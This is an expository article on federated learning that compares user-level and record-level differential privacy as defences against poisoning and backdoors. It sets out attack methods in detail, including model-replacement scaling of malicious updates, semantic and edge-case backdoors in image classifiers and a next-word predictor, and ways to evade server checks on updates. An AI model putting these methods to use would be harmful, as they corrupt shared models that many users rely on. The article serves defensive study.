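# User-level and record-level differential privacy as defences against poisoning and backdoors in federated learning

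## Federated training, backdoor attacks and differential privacy

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold separately. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters. The server averages these changes and sends out the new model. The usual example is a phone keyboard that predicts the next word from what millions of people have typed. This keeps raw data with the clients, but it also gives every client some influence over the shared model, including any client that an attacker controls.

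Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one part of the training data can change the outcome of training. It is meant to protect the people whose data are used. The limit holds whatever the data contain, so it also restricts the effect of malicious contributions, which is why researchers have studied it as a defence against attacks on federated learning.

### One round of federated averaging

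McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. They were working at Google on models for phones, where the most useful training data (everything a person types, including passwords and private messages) are also the data that people would least like to upload. Training proceeds in $T$ rounds. With $N$ clients in total, round $t$ goes as follows:

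1. The server picks $m$ of the $N$ clients at random and sends them the current model, a long list of parameters $w_{t-1}$. The ratio $q = m/N$ is the sampling rate.
2. Each selected client $i$ starts from $w_{t-1}$ and trains for a few passes over its own data, which gives a local model $w_i$.
3. The client returns its update, the difference $\Delta_i = w_i - w_{t-1}$.
4. The server averages the $m$ updates and adds the average to the current model:

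$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Delta_i$$

McMahan's original version weights each client by the number of examples it holds. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the plain average above, which also makes the attack below easier to follow.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks does not always produce a good network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise digits, each on a different small dataset, and averaged their parameters. The average was bad when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging depends on this effect, since all clients in a round start from the same $w_{t-1}$.

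In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) put the total number of phones, $N$, at ten million or more and the number chosen per round, $m$, at 100 to 1,000, so a given phone might take part in one round in ten thousand, or less often. Experiments are much smaller, often with 100 to a few thousand clients, which matters when comparing attack results with real deployments.

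### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means corrupting a model by interfering with its training. An untargeted attacker tries to make the model perform badly in general or to stop training from converging. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes this as an attack on availability and notes that operators can usually detect it by monitoring standard performance metrics. A backdoor attacker wants the model to work normally except on certain inputs, where it gives an output the attacker chose. Main-task accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs, and attack success rate is the share of backdoor test inputs that produce the attacker's output.

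Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, ran a simple example on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They divided the training images among 100 clients and gave the pictures of red cars to one malicious client, which labelled them as cats. The server used ten clients per round for 300 rounds, with the attacker always among them. With no defence in place, the attack success rate reached about 90%, while main-task accuracy fell from 88% to 84%. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would see a modest drop with many possible explanations. (Putting the attacker in every round is generous to the attack. Under random sampling this client would have taken part in about one round in ten.)

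The attacker doesn't need to alter an input to trigger the red-car backdoor, because red cars already exist. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, called such backdoors semantic. One of theirs made a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", which shows the commercial appeal of these attacks. Other backdoors respond to a mark that the attacker must add to the input. In another experiment by Naseri and colleagues, the attacker turned the bottom-right pixel of handwritten digits white and labelled them all as zero. NIST uses "backdoor" only for attacks with an added pattern, whereas work on federated learning generally uses the word for both.

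Attackers also differ in what they can manipulate. In data poisoning, the attacker alters training examples, and the client's software then trains on them as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and can send the server any update. Model poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, since the attacker can always send the update that poisoned data would have produced.

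In practice, model poisoning needs far fewer malicious clients than data poisoning. Under data poisoning, the attacker's update is one of $m$ in the average, and the honest updates mostly dilute it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 a model-poisoning attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker with 20%. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients, model poisoning needed only 8 malicious clients to reach a 50% success rate. For data poisoning on that task, they report 400 clients in their introduction and 2.5% of clients (about 2,000) in their results, either of which is at least 50 times as many.

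### Model replacement

These results use model replacement, which follows from the averaging formula. Suppose the server selects a malicious client $a$ in round $t$. The attacker first prepares a backdoored model $w^*$ by training the current global model on a mixture of correct examples, which keep main-task accuracy high, and backdoored examples. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put 20 backdoored images in each batch of 64.

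If the attacker now sent the plain difference $w^* - w_{t-1}$, the server would divide it by $m$ and the global model would move only $1/m$ of the way towards $w^*$. To get all the way there, the attacker sets $w_t = w^*$ in the averaging formula and solves for its own update:

$$\Delta_a = m\,(w^* - w_{t-1}) - \sum_{i \neq a} \Delta_i$$

The attacker does not know the other clients' updates. Late in training, however, the model has nearly converged and those updates largely cancel, so the attacker can ignore the sum and send

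$$\Delta_a \approx m\,(w^* - w_{t-1}).$$

When the server averages the updates, it divides by $m$, the number of clients per round, which cancels the attacker's scaling factor of $m$. The new global model is therefore the attacker's model $w^*$ plus the average contribution of the honest clients, which is small. With 100 clients per round, the attacker sends an update 100 times as long as the difference between $w^*$ and the current global model.

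The exact factor depends on the server's averaging rule. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a rule that multiplies the sum of updates by $\eta/N$, where $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, so the attacker must scale by $N/\eta$. This equals $m$ only if $\eta = N/m$. In their image experiment $N$ was 100 and $\eta$ was 1, so the factor was 100 although each round had only ten clients. Sun and colleagues attacked a version in which the server weights clients by their number of examples. In that version, with a server learning rate of 1, the factor is the total number of examples in the round divided by the attacker's number. An attacker who does not know these quantities can raise the factor from round to round and check how well the backdoor works. The factor does not have to be exact, since factors well below the full 100 still gave high success rates in the word-prediction task.

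One malicious client, selected in one round, immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100%, with no visible effect on main-task accuracy. The backdoor then fades as honest clients keep training. How quickly it fades depends on the backdoor, but even a fairly poor one in the word predictor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors inserted in the first rounds of training disappear quickly because honest updates, which the derivation assumed to be negligible, are still large then and overwrite them.

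Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) arrived at much the same scaling in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, where the malicious client multiplies its update by the inverse of its weight in the average. With ten clients, all active in every round, a factor of ten made the global model classify one chosen picture of a sandal as a sneaker with high confidence after the third round. This result is narrower than the single-round attack because it concerns one image and an attacker who is always present. The malicious update on its own gave a model with much lower validation accuracy than the global model, so a server that tested updates one by one could have caught it. Adding terms to the attacker's training objective that penalise conspicuous updates allowed the attack to escape detection in most rounds. A further version, which alternates between optimising the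 ordinary training loss and the attacker's goal, escaped detection in almost all rounds.

A server may not be able to run such checks. Updates can leak information about the data behind them, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that this also hides an attacker's update. Honest clients also hold very different data, especially on phones, so an unusual update often comes from an honest user with unusual data.

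The 2018 results left open how serious the threat was. Sun and colleagues tested backdoors on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attack aimed to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted digits, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues had given every image with the backdoor feature to the attacker. Under these conditions, the attack weakened once malicious clients made up less than 1% of the total, which would be 100,000 compromised devices in a service with ten million phones.

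*Attack of the Tails* (2020), whose subtitle directly answers Sun's title, targeted the weak point in that reassurance by introducing edge-case backdoors. These use inputs that look easy to classify but rarely occur in training or test data, so honest clients have few correct examples with which to undo the damage. The paper also proves that a model robust to backdoors in general would have to be robust to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a finished model), and achieving that robustness is itself a major unsolved problem. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) later described an attack that could make a model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks while still classifying other planes correctly, and *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) presented another semantic attack.

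Defending federated learning by searching for the attacker therefore looks difficult. An alternative is to cap each participant's influence, whether or not the server can tell who is malicious.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy provides a cap of this kind. It is a property of a randomised procedure, such as a whole training run, rather than of any single model that comes out of it. Let $M$ be the procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one unit of data. $M$ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

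$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta.$$

The inequality must hold in both directions, since $D$ and $D'$ can swap places. Smaller values of ε are stricter. At ε = 0.1 the presence of one unit can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to about 1.1, at ε = 1 by up to about 2.7, and at ε = 5 by up to about 148. The term δ, often $10^{-5}$, is the small amount by which the probability may exceed the bound set by that factor. The definition does not specify the unit, which in federated learning can be all of one client's data or a single training example.

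Four ideas turn the definition into something a training procedure can satisfy.

- **Sensitivity** is the largest change that one unit can make to a computation's result before any noise. Plain federated averaging has no finite sensitivity to a client, because a client can send an update of any length, and model replacement exploits exactly this freedom.
- **The Gaussian mechanism** adds random noise from a normal distribution to each coordinate of the result, in proportion to the sensitivity. For ε below 1, a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$ times the sensitivity is enough, which comes to about 9.7 times the sensitivity at ε = 0.5 and δ = $10^{-5}$.
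- **Composition** covers repeated use of the same data: $T$ rounds that each satisfy (ε, δ) together satisfy at least (Tε, Tδ). By that simple sum, 300 rounds at ε = 0.1 would come to a useless ε = 30, so practical systems use more careful accounting methods that prove much smaller totals for the same noise.
- **Post-processing** means that no later computation on the output can weaken the guarantee, provided it does not go back to the data. Once a model has come out of a differentially private training run, its predictions carry the same guarantee.

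Differential privacy limits poisoning because it bounds how much one unit of data can change the probability of any training outcome, even if that unit is malicious. Let $D'$ be the honest data, $D$ the same data with one malicious unit added, and $E$ the set of models that call a particular red car a cat. If training on the honest data produces such a model in 1% of runs, then with ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-5}$, training on the poisoned data can produce one in at most about 2.7% of runs, however the attacker designs the malicious unit. Xie and colleagues start from this intuition. NIST also describes the defence as a direct consequence of the definition, but warns that private models may be less accurate.

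The guarantee can weaken quickly as ε grows. By the same arithmetic, the bound in the red-car example rises to 148% at ε = 5, which rules out nothing. The bound is also looser for an attacker who controls several units than for one who controls a single unit. Even then, clipping and noise may still hinder an attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tested them against model replacement and found that they gave partial protection but reduced main-task accuracy.

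## What one unit is: the two guarantees and how each is trained

Differential privacy compares training on two adjacent datasets, which differ in one unit of data. The meaning of any ε depends on which datasets count as adjacent. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two versions of the combined data of all clients. At record level, they are adjacent if one equals the other plus a single training example. At user level, they are adjacent if one equals the other plus all the examples of one client.

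McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, chose user-level privacy for keyboard models because record-level privacy protects too little there. Every word a person types is a training example, so one person can contribute many thousands of examples and may type the same secret several times. A record-level guarantee limits what the model can reveal about any one occurrence, but the model could still learn the secret from all of them together. The guarantee has the same gap against poisoning, because it bounds the effect of only one bad example and a malicious client can supply thousands.

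Differing by one client also has two definitions. McMahan and colleagues add or remove a client. In their poisoning analysis, Xie and colleagues keep the number of clients fixed and replace one client's data. Adding a client fits an attacker who joins with an extra phone, and replacing one fits an attacker who takes over a participating phone. A replacement amounts to a removal followed by an addition, so an algorithm with a given ε for adding or removing clients has at most 2ε for replacing them. At ε = 3, this doubling raises the multiplier in the privacy inequality from about 20 to about 400.

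### Training with a user-level guarantee

Two groups published nearly the same user-level algorithm in late 2017: McMahan's at Google, and Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*. Both kept federated averaging and changed how the updates enter the average. The server selects clients and they train as before. In its simplest form, the new averaging step goes as follows:

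1. The server clips each update. It leaves any update of length $S$ or less alone and shrinks a longer one to length $S$ without changing its direction:
$$\mathrm{clip}(\Delta_i, S) = \Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right)$$
2. The server sums the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zS$ to every coordinate of the sum.
3. The server divides the result by $m$ and adds it to the model:
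$$w_t = w_{t-1} + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i} \mathrm{clip}(\Delta_i, S) + \mathcal{N}(0, z^2S^2 I)\right)$$

Clipping gives the sum of client updates a finite sensitivity, which plain federated averaging lacks. Adding or removing one client changes the sum by at most $S$, whatever data that client holds, so noise proportional to $S$ is enough for the Gaussian mechanism.

In McMahan's version, each client enters a round independently with probability $q$, so the number of participants varies. The server divides by the expected number, $qN$, because dividing by the actual number would let one client's presence change the weight of everyone else's update. McMahan's full algorithm also weights clients by how many examples they hold, up to a cap. Geyer and colleagues avoid the varying number of participants by drawing exactly $m$ clients.

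Both groups tracked the total privacy loss with a method called the moments accountant, which makes use of random selection. A given client is absent from most rounds, and an observer of the models doesn't know which ones, so each round reveals less about that client than it would if everyone always took part. The effect is large when there are many clients. McMahan and colleagues calculated that a million rounds of training, with 1,000 clients per round and $z = 1$, would give ε = 8.13 in a population of a million users and 0.88 in a billion.

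Their main experiment trained a next-word predictor on a public dataset with 763,430 users, about 5,000 of whom took part in each round. The clipping threshold was 15 and the noise multiplier works out at 1, so each coordinate of the sum received noise with a standard deviation of 15. Dividing the sum by 5,000 reduced this to 0.003. The private model matched the non-private baseline's 17.5% accuracy, with a guarantee of (4.6, $10^{-9}$). It took roughly 60 times as much computation, because the baseline needed only 100 users per round.

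Differential privacy reduces accuracy more when there are fewer clients. Geyer and colleagues trained digit classifiers at ε = 8 and stopped each run when δ reached a preset limit. Without privacy, their model for 100 clients was 97% accurate. With privacy, accuracy was 78% for 100 clients, 92% for 1,000 and 96% for 10,000. The run with 100 clients had the loosest limit on δ but still reached it after 11 rounds, compared with 412 rounds for the run with 10,000.

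A low threshold $S$ discards much of what honest clients have learned, and a high one requires more noise. McMahan and colleagues tuned $S$ by experiment. Geyer and colleagues set it in each round to the median length of the updates, so about half are clipped. They computed this median without adding noise, which they admit strictly violates the guarantee, though they considered the leak small.

The two papers also differ on who clips the updates. In McMahan's pseudocode, each client clips its own update before sending it, and the server adds the noise. The guarantee is the same as long as every client follows the protocol, but a malicious client could skip the clipping. Xie and colleagues therefore assume a trusted server that both clips the updates and adds the noise.

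### Training with a record-level guarantee

Record-level training applies the same two operations inside each client's own training. The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which comes from training on a single central dataset. Ordinary training takes a small batch of records, computes for each one the gradient (the direction in which changing the parameters would most increase the error on that record), and moves the parameters a short way against the average gradient. DP-SGD clips every record's gradient $g(x)$ to length $C$ before summing, and then adds noise. For a batch of $b$ records, the client uses

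$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{x \in \text{batch}} \mathrm{clip}(g(x), C) + \mathcal{N}(0, z^2C^2 I)\right).$$

This is the user-level formula with records in place of clients and gradients in place of updates. One record can change the sum by at most $C$, so the noise hides whether that record is present.

Xie and colleagues analyse two ways of using DP-SGD in federated learning. In the one-step version, each selected client takes a single DP-SGD step per round and the server averages the results. A record affects a round only if the server selects its client, with probability $q$, and the client samples that record for its batch, with probability $p$. The privacy analysis for an earlier system, Dopamine, used only $p$. Xie and colleagues use both probabilities, which gives a sampling rate of $pq$ and a smaller ε for the same noise. If the server picks one client in ten and the client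 samples one record in a hundred, a given record enters training about once in a thousand rounds.

Their analysis also uses the fact that the $m$ clients add noise independently. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation $\sqrt{m}$ times that of a single client's noise, while one record can still shift the sum by only $C$. This extra protection holds against someone who sees only the global model, but not against a server that sees each client's update separately, because each update contains only that client's noise.

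Taking one step per round is usually impractical because it requires too much communication. In the many-step version, a client takes many DP-SGD steps before sending its update, as in ordinary federated averaging. Each client keeps its own running total of ε, which grows only in rounds when the server selects that client. After training, the global model's ε is the largest of these totals. If three hospitals finish at 0.8, 1.2 and 2, the global guarantee is ε = 2 rather than their sum, 4.

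Taking the maximum works because any one record belongs to only one client. Changing that record directly alters only that client's computations. It affects other clients' computations only through the noisy updates that the client has already sent. By the post-processing rule, nothing the server or the other clients do with those updates can weaken the guarantee. The argument fails if two clients hold the same record, such as two hospitals with copies of one patient's scan, because changing the scan then changes both datasets.

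Nothing in this accounting measures how far the global model would move if all of one client's records changed at once.

### The unit protected and the place of the noise

The algorithms above differ in what they protect and where they add noise. These are separate choices, but they are easy to confuse because the best-known user-level algorithm adds noise at the server, while the usual record-level algorithm adds it at the clients.

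Where the noise is added determines whom the clients have to trust. If the server adds it, the server sees the updates before they are private, whereas clients that add it themselves also have some protection from the server. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose client-run DP-SGD in *Your Privacy My Cloak* because they assumed a server that follows the protocol but may try to learn about the data.

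Clients can also add the noise for a user-level guarantee. In cpSGD, which Xie and colleagues describe, each client clips its whole update, rounds it to a coarse set of values to save bandwidth, and adds noise before sending it. If the system also uses secure aggregation, each client needs to add only its share of the total noise.

The fourth combination, record-level privacy with noise from the server, is rare in federated learning. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) points out that a federated server can query users but not their individual examples. The server receives one update per client, in which the contributions of that client's records are already mixed together.

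| | Server adds the noise | Clients add the noise |
|---|---|---|
| User-level | Federated averaging with clipped updates (McMahan and colleagues; Geyer and colleagues) | cpSGD: each client clips its whole update and adds noise |
| Record-level | Rare, since the server cannot see individual records | DP-SGD on each client (Xie and colleagues; Li and colleagues) |

Much of the confusion in work on backdoors comes from the names that Naseri and colleagues gave to the two algorithms they compared. Their "central" differential privacy is the top left cell of the table, and their "local" differential privacy is the bottom right, so their comparison changes both the unit and the place. A guarantee of ε = 3 therefore applies to a whole client under their central algorithm but to a single record under their local one.

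The word "local" adds to the problem because it has an older and stronger meaning. Naseri and colleagues give the standard formal definition, which requires the noisy output to look nearly the same for any two inputs. A client's input is its whole dataset, so this definition, read literally, would hide everything about the client, even from the server. But DP-SGD hides only one record, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

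### Converting one guarantee into the other

A user-level guarantee also covers single records. Suppose training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy whenever one client's data are replaced with any other data. Removing one record from that client's data is one such replacement, so the same (ε, δ) holds for that record. If the guarantee is instead for adding or removing a client, removing a record takes two steps (remove the client, then add it back without the record), and ε becomes 2ε.

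Going from records to clients is much more expensive. Suppose training satisfies a record-level (ε, δ), and $D_0$ and $D_k$ differ in $k$ records. One can get from $D_0$ to $D_k$ by changing one record at a time. The first two steps give

$$\Pr[M(D_0) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_1) \in E] + \delta \le e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_2) \in E] + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta.$$

Each further step multiplies everything so far by another $e^{\varepsilon}$ and adds another δ. After $k$ steps the δ terms form a geometric series, and the result is a guarantee for groups of $k$ records:

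$$\left(k\varepsilon,\ \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta\right)$$

This property is called group privacy. It applies to any unit, so with a user-level guarantee the same formula covers $k$ malicious clients.

If a client has 100 records and the record-level guarantee is (0.1, $10^{-5}$), which would be very strict by current standards, the guarantee for all 100 records together has an ε of 10 and a δ of about 2.1. A guarantee with δ above 1 rules out nothing, because no probability exceeds 1.

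The guarantee stops being useful in practice well before that point. For 10 records, the formula gives ε = 1 and δ = 0.00016, which is still meaningful. In the earlier red-car example, where 1% of honest training runs produce a model that calls the car a cat, the bound for 10 poisoned records is about 2.7%. The bound passes 100% at 46 records, although δ is still below 0.01.

Better accounting can remove part of this loss. The formula above uses only the pair (ε, δ) and assumes the worst case at every step. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, instead analyses how DP-SGD processes a group of records. Each of the $k$ records enters a given batch with small probability, so usually few or none are present. If $j$ are present, they can shift the sum by at most $jC$. Using the distribution of $j$ gives the exact privacy guarantee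 for the group, assuming an observer sees the model after every step.

Ganesh tested this on a standard setting for CIFAR-10, with 2,000 steps, a sampling probability of 1% and δ fixed at $10^{-6}$. The exact ε grew almost in proportion to group size, up to groups of about 50, while the ε from a generic conversion much like the one above grew exponentially. The conversion has to start from a far smaller δ for one record to keep the group's δ at $10^{-6}$, and with $z = 1$ a widely used software library had numerical problems and returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more.

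However, exact accounting mainly improves δ. If ε grows in proportion to the number of records, the client with 100 records still has an ε of about 10, so an outcome can become 22,000 times as likely. Getting a useful user-level guarantee this way requires a very small ε per record or few records per client.

Ganesh and Charles took the second route for language models in data centres, where the trainer can see which examples belong to whom. They capped the number of examples per user and compared DP-SGD, with enough extra noise to protect all of a user's examples, with sampling whole users, as federated learning does. Sampling whole users gave better models in most cases, and the exceptions were runs on one of the two datasets with strict privacy or little computation. For phones, McMahan and colleagues had rejected converting a record-level guarantee into a user-level one in 2017 because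 it would lose too much privacy.

### Where each level is used

Xie and colleagues associate user-level privacy with cross-device federated learning, in which the clients are phones or similar devices, and record-level privacy with cross-silo federated learning, in which they are organisations such as hospitals and banks. One reason is that a phone usually has one user, so protecting the client protects that person, whereas a hospital holds the records of many patients, who each care about their own. The other reason is that user-level privacy adds more noise to the average when there are fewer clients. The noise has standard deviation $zS/m$, which is 0.0002 times $zS$ with 5,000 phones per round and 0.2 times $zS$ with five banks. Geyer and colleagues suggested hospitals as a use for user-level privacy, but they had several hundred in mind.

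#### Phone keyboards

The best-documented deployment is Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android, which uses user-level privacy. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that the first production model with a formal guarantee, a next-word predictor for Spanish, dates to February 2022. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025 all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data had differential privacy guarantees.

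These models are trained with DP-FTRL, which *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes. The accounting for the algorithm above depends on the server choosing clients at random, but phones are available only when they are charging, idle and on Wi-Fi. DP-FTRL does not need random selection. It still clips each update, but it correlates the noise across rounds, and its guarantee depends on how often a phone takes part and how many rounds lie between that phone's contributions.

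Google reports privacy in a related unit, zero-concentrated differential privacy, whose parameter ρ converts to ε by the formula $\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$. The 2022 Spanish model had ρ = 0.81, or about ε = 9.4 at δ = $10^{-10}$. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent figures. A new English model had ρ = 0.215 (about ε = 4.7 at the same δ), and the production model it was tested against had ρ = 0.641 (about ε = 8.3). In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each arm, typing speed and the rate at which people corrected suggestions were about the same for both models.

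Most of this improvement came from better scheduling. In the older system, a phone could contribute once every six days, which allowed up to eight contributions over 5,000 rounds, as few as 561 rounds apart. The new system collects the data before planning the rounds, so each phone contributes at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. To reach ρ = 0.232, the old schedule would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54, while the new one needed 5.16.

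The new system also moves training from phones to Google's servers. Previously, phones computed the updates, and Google combined secure aggregation with noise that the phones added. Phones now upload encrypted training data, which only approved programs running in secure hardware on the servers can decrypt. Those programs also do the training, clipping and noise addition. An attacker who controls a phone in such a system can still falsify its data but can no longer choose the update directly.

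Xu's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* gives a common yardstick for privacy in machine learning, in which ε = 10 is reasonable and ε = 1 is strong, provided δ is small. Gboard's ε of 4.7 falls between the two. It is a weak limit on poisoning because it allows one phone to make an outcome up to about 106 times as likely. A bound of that size constrains only outcomes that would otherwise have a probability below 1%.

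#### Banks and hospitals

For banks and hospitals, the published figures come mostly from experiments and pilots. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026) simulated five banks with 200,000 synthetic payments each, and each bank ran DP-SGD on its own payments. The work involved NVIDIA and several large banks, including J.P. Morgan and the Royal Bank of Canada. The F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.920 without privacy, 0.879 at ε = 10 and 0.791 at ε = 1. All three scores beat the average of 0.643 for banks that trained alone.

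Each record in this experiment is one payment, so an ε of 1 per payment becomes about 10 for a customer with ten payments at one bank. For a whole bank, the guarantee is meaningless. Roth and colleagues did not test poisoning and assumed that all the banks were honest.

In health care, *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes differential privacy as protection for individual records, but considers secure aggregation the more practical starting point because it adds no noise. *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that client-side differential privacy with ε below 2 reduced performance in predicting cardiovascular risk by less than 2%. "Client-side" specifies only where the noise is added, and an ε of 2 means something very different for one patient's record than for a whole hospital's data.

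An ε applies only to the computation it was set for. A hospital pilot in *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) trained a federated model with two other hospitals and also used differential privacy at ε = 2. That ε applied to statistical queries for the hospital's reports, so it cannot be used to judge the federated model's resistance to poisoning.

#### Comparing published values

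A smaller ε can mean weaker protection if the unit is also smaller. *Google releases VaultGemma 1B with differential privacy* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that Google's VaultGemma, a language model that is not federated, has ε ≤ 2 at a δ of about $10^{-10}$, where the unit is one sequence of text. By the group formula, someone whose writing fills three sequences is at ε = 6, which is weaker protection than Gboard's ε of 4.7 for everything a phone contributes. The unit can also be limited by time. The blog *Ted is writing things* lists several Apple systems with ε between 2 and 16, where the unit is one user's data from one day.

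Companies often don't publish enough to make such comparisons. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that they disclose too little about their settings and that ε varies more widely in industry than in academic research. One response is a public registry, such as the one in OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*, which lists the privacy unit next to the parameters. Howarth, Altman and colleagues (2025) set out a similar plan in a NIST draft, *A Community‐Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*. NIST's official guidance is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). According to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the compliance firm Captain Compliance, the guidance recommends user-level privacy as the safest default, with a cap on each user's contribution where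 necessary.

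## How clipping limits a malicious update

Model replacement works only if the server accepts an update of any length. User-level training instead clips every update to a maximum length $S$, which limits what an attacker can do in one round even without noise.

### The limit per round

Suppose $k$ of the $m$ clients in a round are malicious. Their joint contribution to the average is the sum of their clipped updates divided by $m$. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, and no clipped update is longer than $S$, so

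$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}} \mathrm{clip}(\Delta_i, S)\right\rVert \le \frac{kS}{m}.$$

This bound does not depend on the attacker's scaling factor. If an update is already longer than $S$, scaling it up further does not change the clipped update, because clipping keeps the direction and reduces the length to $S$.

Suppose the server averages updates from $m = 30$ clients per round, the clipping bound is $S = 3$, and the attacker's backdoored model is at distance 6 from the current global model. Without clipping, one malicious client can send an update of length 180 and replace the model in a single round. With clipping, the server shortens that update to 3 and divides it by 30, so the model moves by 0.1. The attacker would therefore need to participate at least 60 times to cover the whole distance. With 3,383 clients in total, the server selects each one about once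 in 113 rounds, so a lone attacker would need about 6,800 rounds.

For an attacker with many clients, the fraction $f$ of all clients that are malicious matters more than the number in any one round. A round of $m$ clients includes $k = fm$ malicious ones on average, so the average push per round is at most $fS$, which does not depend on $m$. With a clipping bound of $S = 3$, moving the model a distance of 6 takes about 60 rounds if 3.3% of clients are malicious, 600 rounds at 0.33% and 20,000 rounds at 0.01%.

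The bound assumes that the server weights all clients equally. If it instead weights them by the number of examples they report, a client can increase its influence by overstating that number, unless the server caps the weights. The bound also assumes a server learning rate of 1 and scales in proportion to any other rate.

The bound limits only the size of what malicious clients add directly, not its direction. Honest clients then start the next round from the shifted model. If they hold correct examples of the targeted inputs, their training pulls the model back, and the attacker needs more than 60 participations. If they hold none, little stops the small shifts from adding up. Whether a backdoor survives clipping therefore depends on how fast the shifts accumulate compared with how fast honest training undoes them.

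### Clipping each record instead

Record-level clipping sets a similar bound inside each client. Before noise is added, $j$ poisoned records in a DP-SGD batch of $b$ contribute at most $jC/b$ to the average gradient. With $C = 1$, a batch of 50 and a client learning rate of 0.1, one poisoned record moves the client's local model by at most 0.002 per step.

If all 50 records are poisoned, the limit is 0.1 per step, the same as for an honest client. After 100 steps the update can have a length of up to 10, and the server averages it without shortening it because nothing clips the update as a whole. Honest updates would rarely get that long, since gradients from varied records point in different directions and partly cancel, but an attacker can choose poisoned records whose gradients point in similar directions. A malicious client can therefore follow the record-level protocol exactly and still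 send an update at least as large as an honest one.

Per-record clipping is useful against an attacker who can insert a few bad records into the data of an honest client, such as a hospital. It does little against a client whose data are all bad, and a client that controls its own software can skip the clipping. The server can instead clip every update it receives, however the client produced it.

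### An early test of clipping against backdoors

Sun and colleagues also tested server clipping in their 2019 experiments on handwritten digits, which used 30 clients per round. Each client held about 100 images by one writer and trained a small convolutional network on them for five passes. The attackers targeted only the 7s of 30 writers, about 300 images.

In the main runs, one attacker appeared either in every round or in every tenth round, corresponding to 3.3% or 0.33% of clients being malicious. Random selection gave similar results but was slightly worse for the attacker. The attackers knew the clipping threshold, so they trained a backdoored model close enough to the global model that the scaled-up update fit within the threshold and the server did not shorten it. This attack is stronger than plain model replacement because the attacker optimises the backdoor for the update length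 that clipping allows.

Sun and colleagues tried clipping thresholds of 3, 5 and 10 with an attacker in every round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2. A threshold of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy, but a threshold of 5 did not stop it. They plotted success rates over training without giving summary figures, so it is easier to tell which thresholds worked than how much of the backdoor remained.

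The fraction of malicious clients had a large effect with or without clipping. The reason is less obvious without clipping, since a single attacker can replace the whole model. Honest clients, who had correctly labelled 7s, probably repaired the model between attacks. With clipping, the fraction also limits how far attackers can push the model each round. At 3.3%, a threshold of 5 allowed a push of 0.17 per round, which was enough for the attack to succeed, while the 0.1 allowed by a threshold of 3 was not. At 0.33%, even a threshold of 10 allows an average of only 0.033 per round.

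With a clipping threshold of 10, the attack also became harder as the number of target writers rose from 10 to 50. This is because a network of fixed size has to learn more exceptions, and honest clients hold more examples that contradict them.

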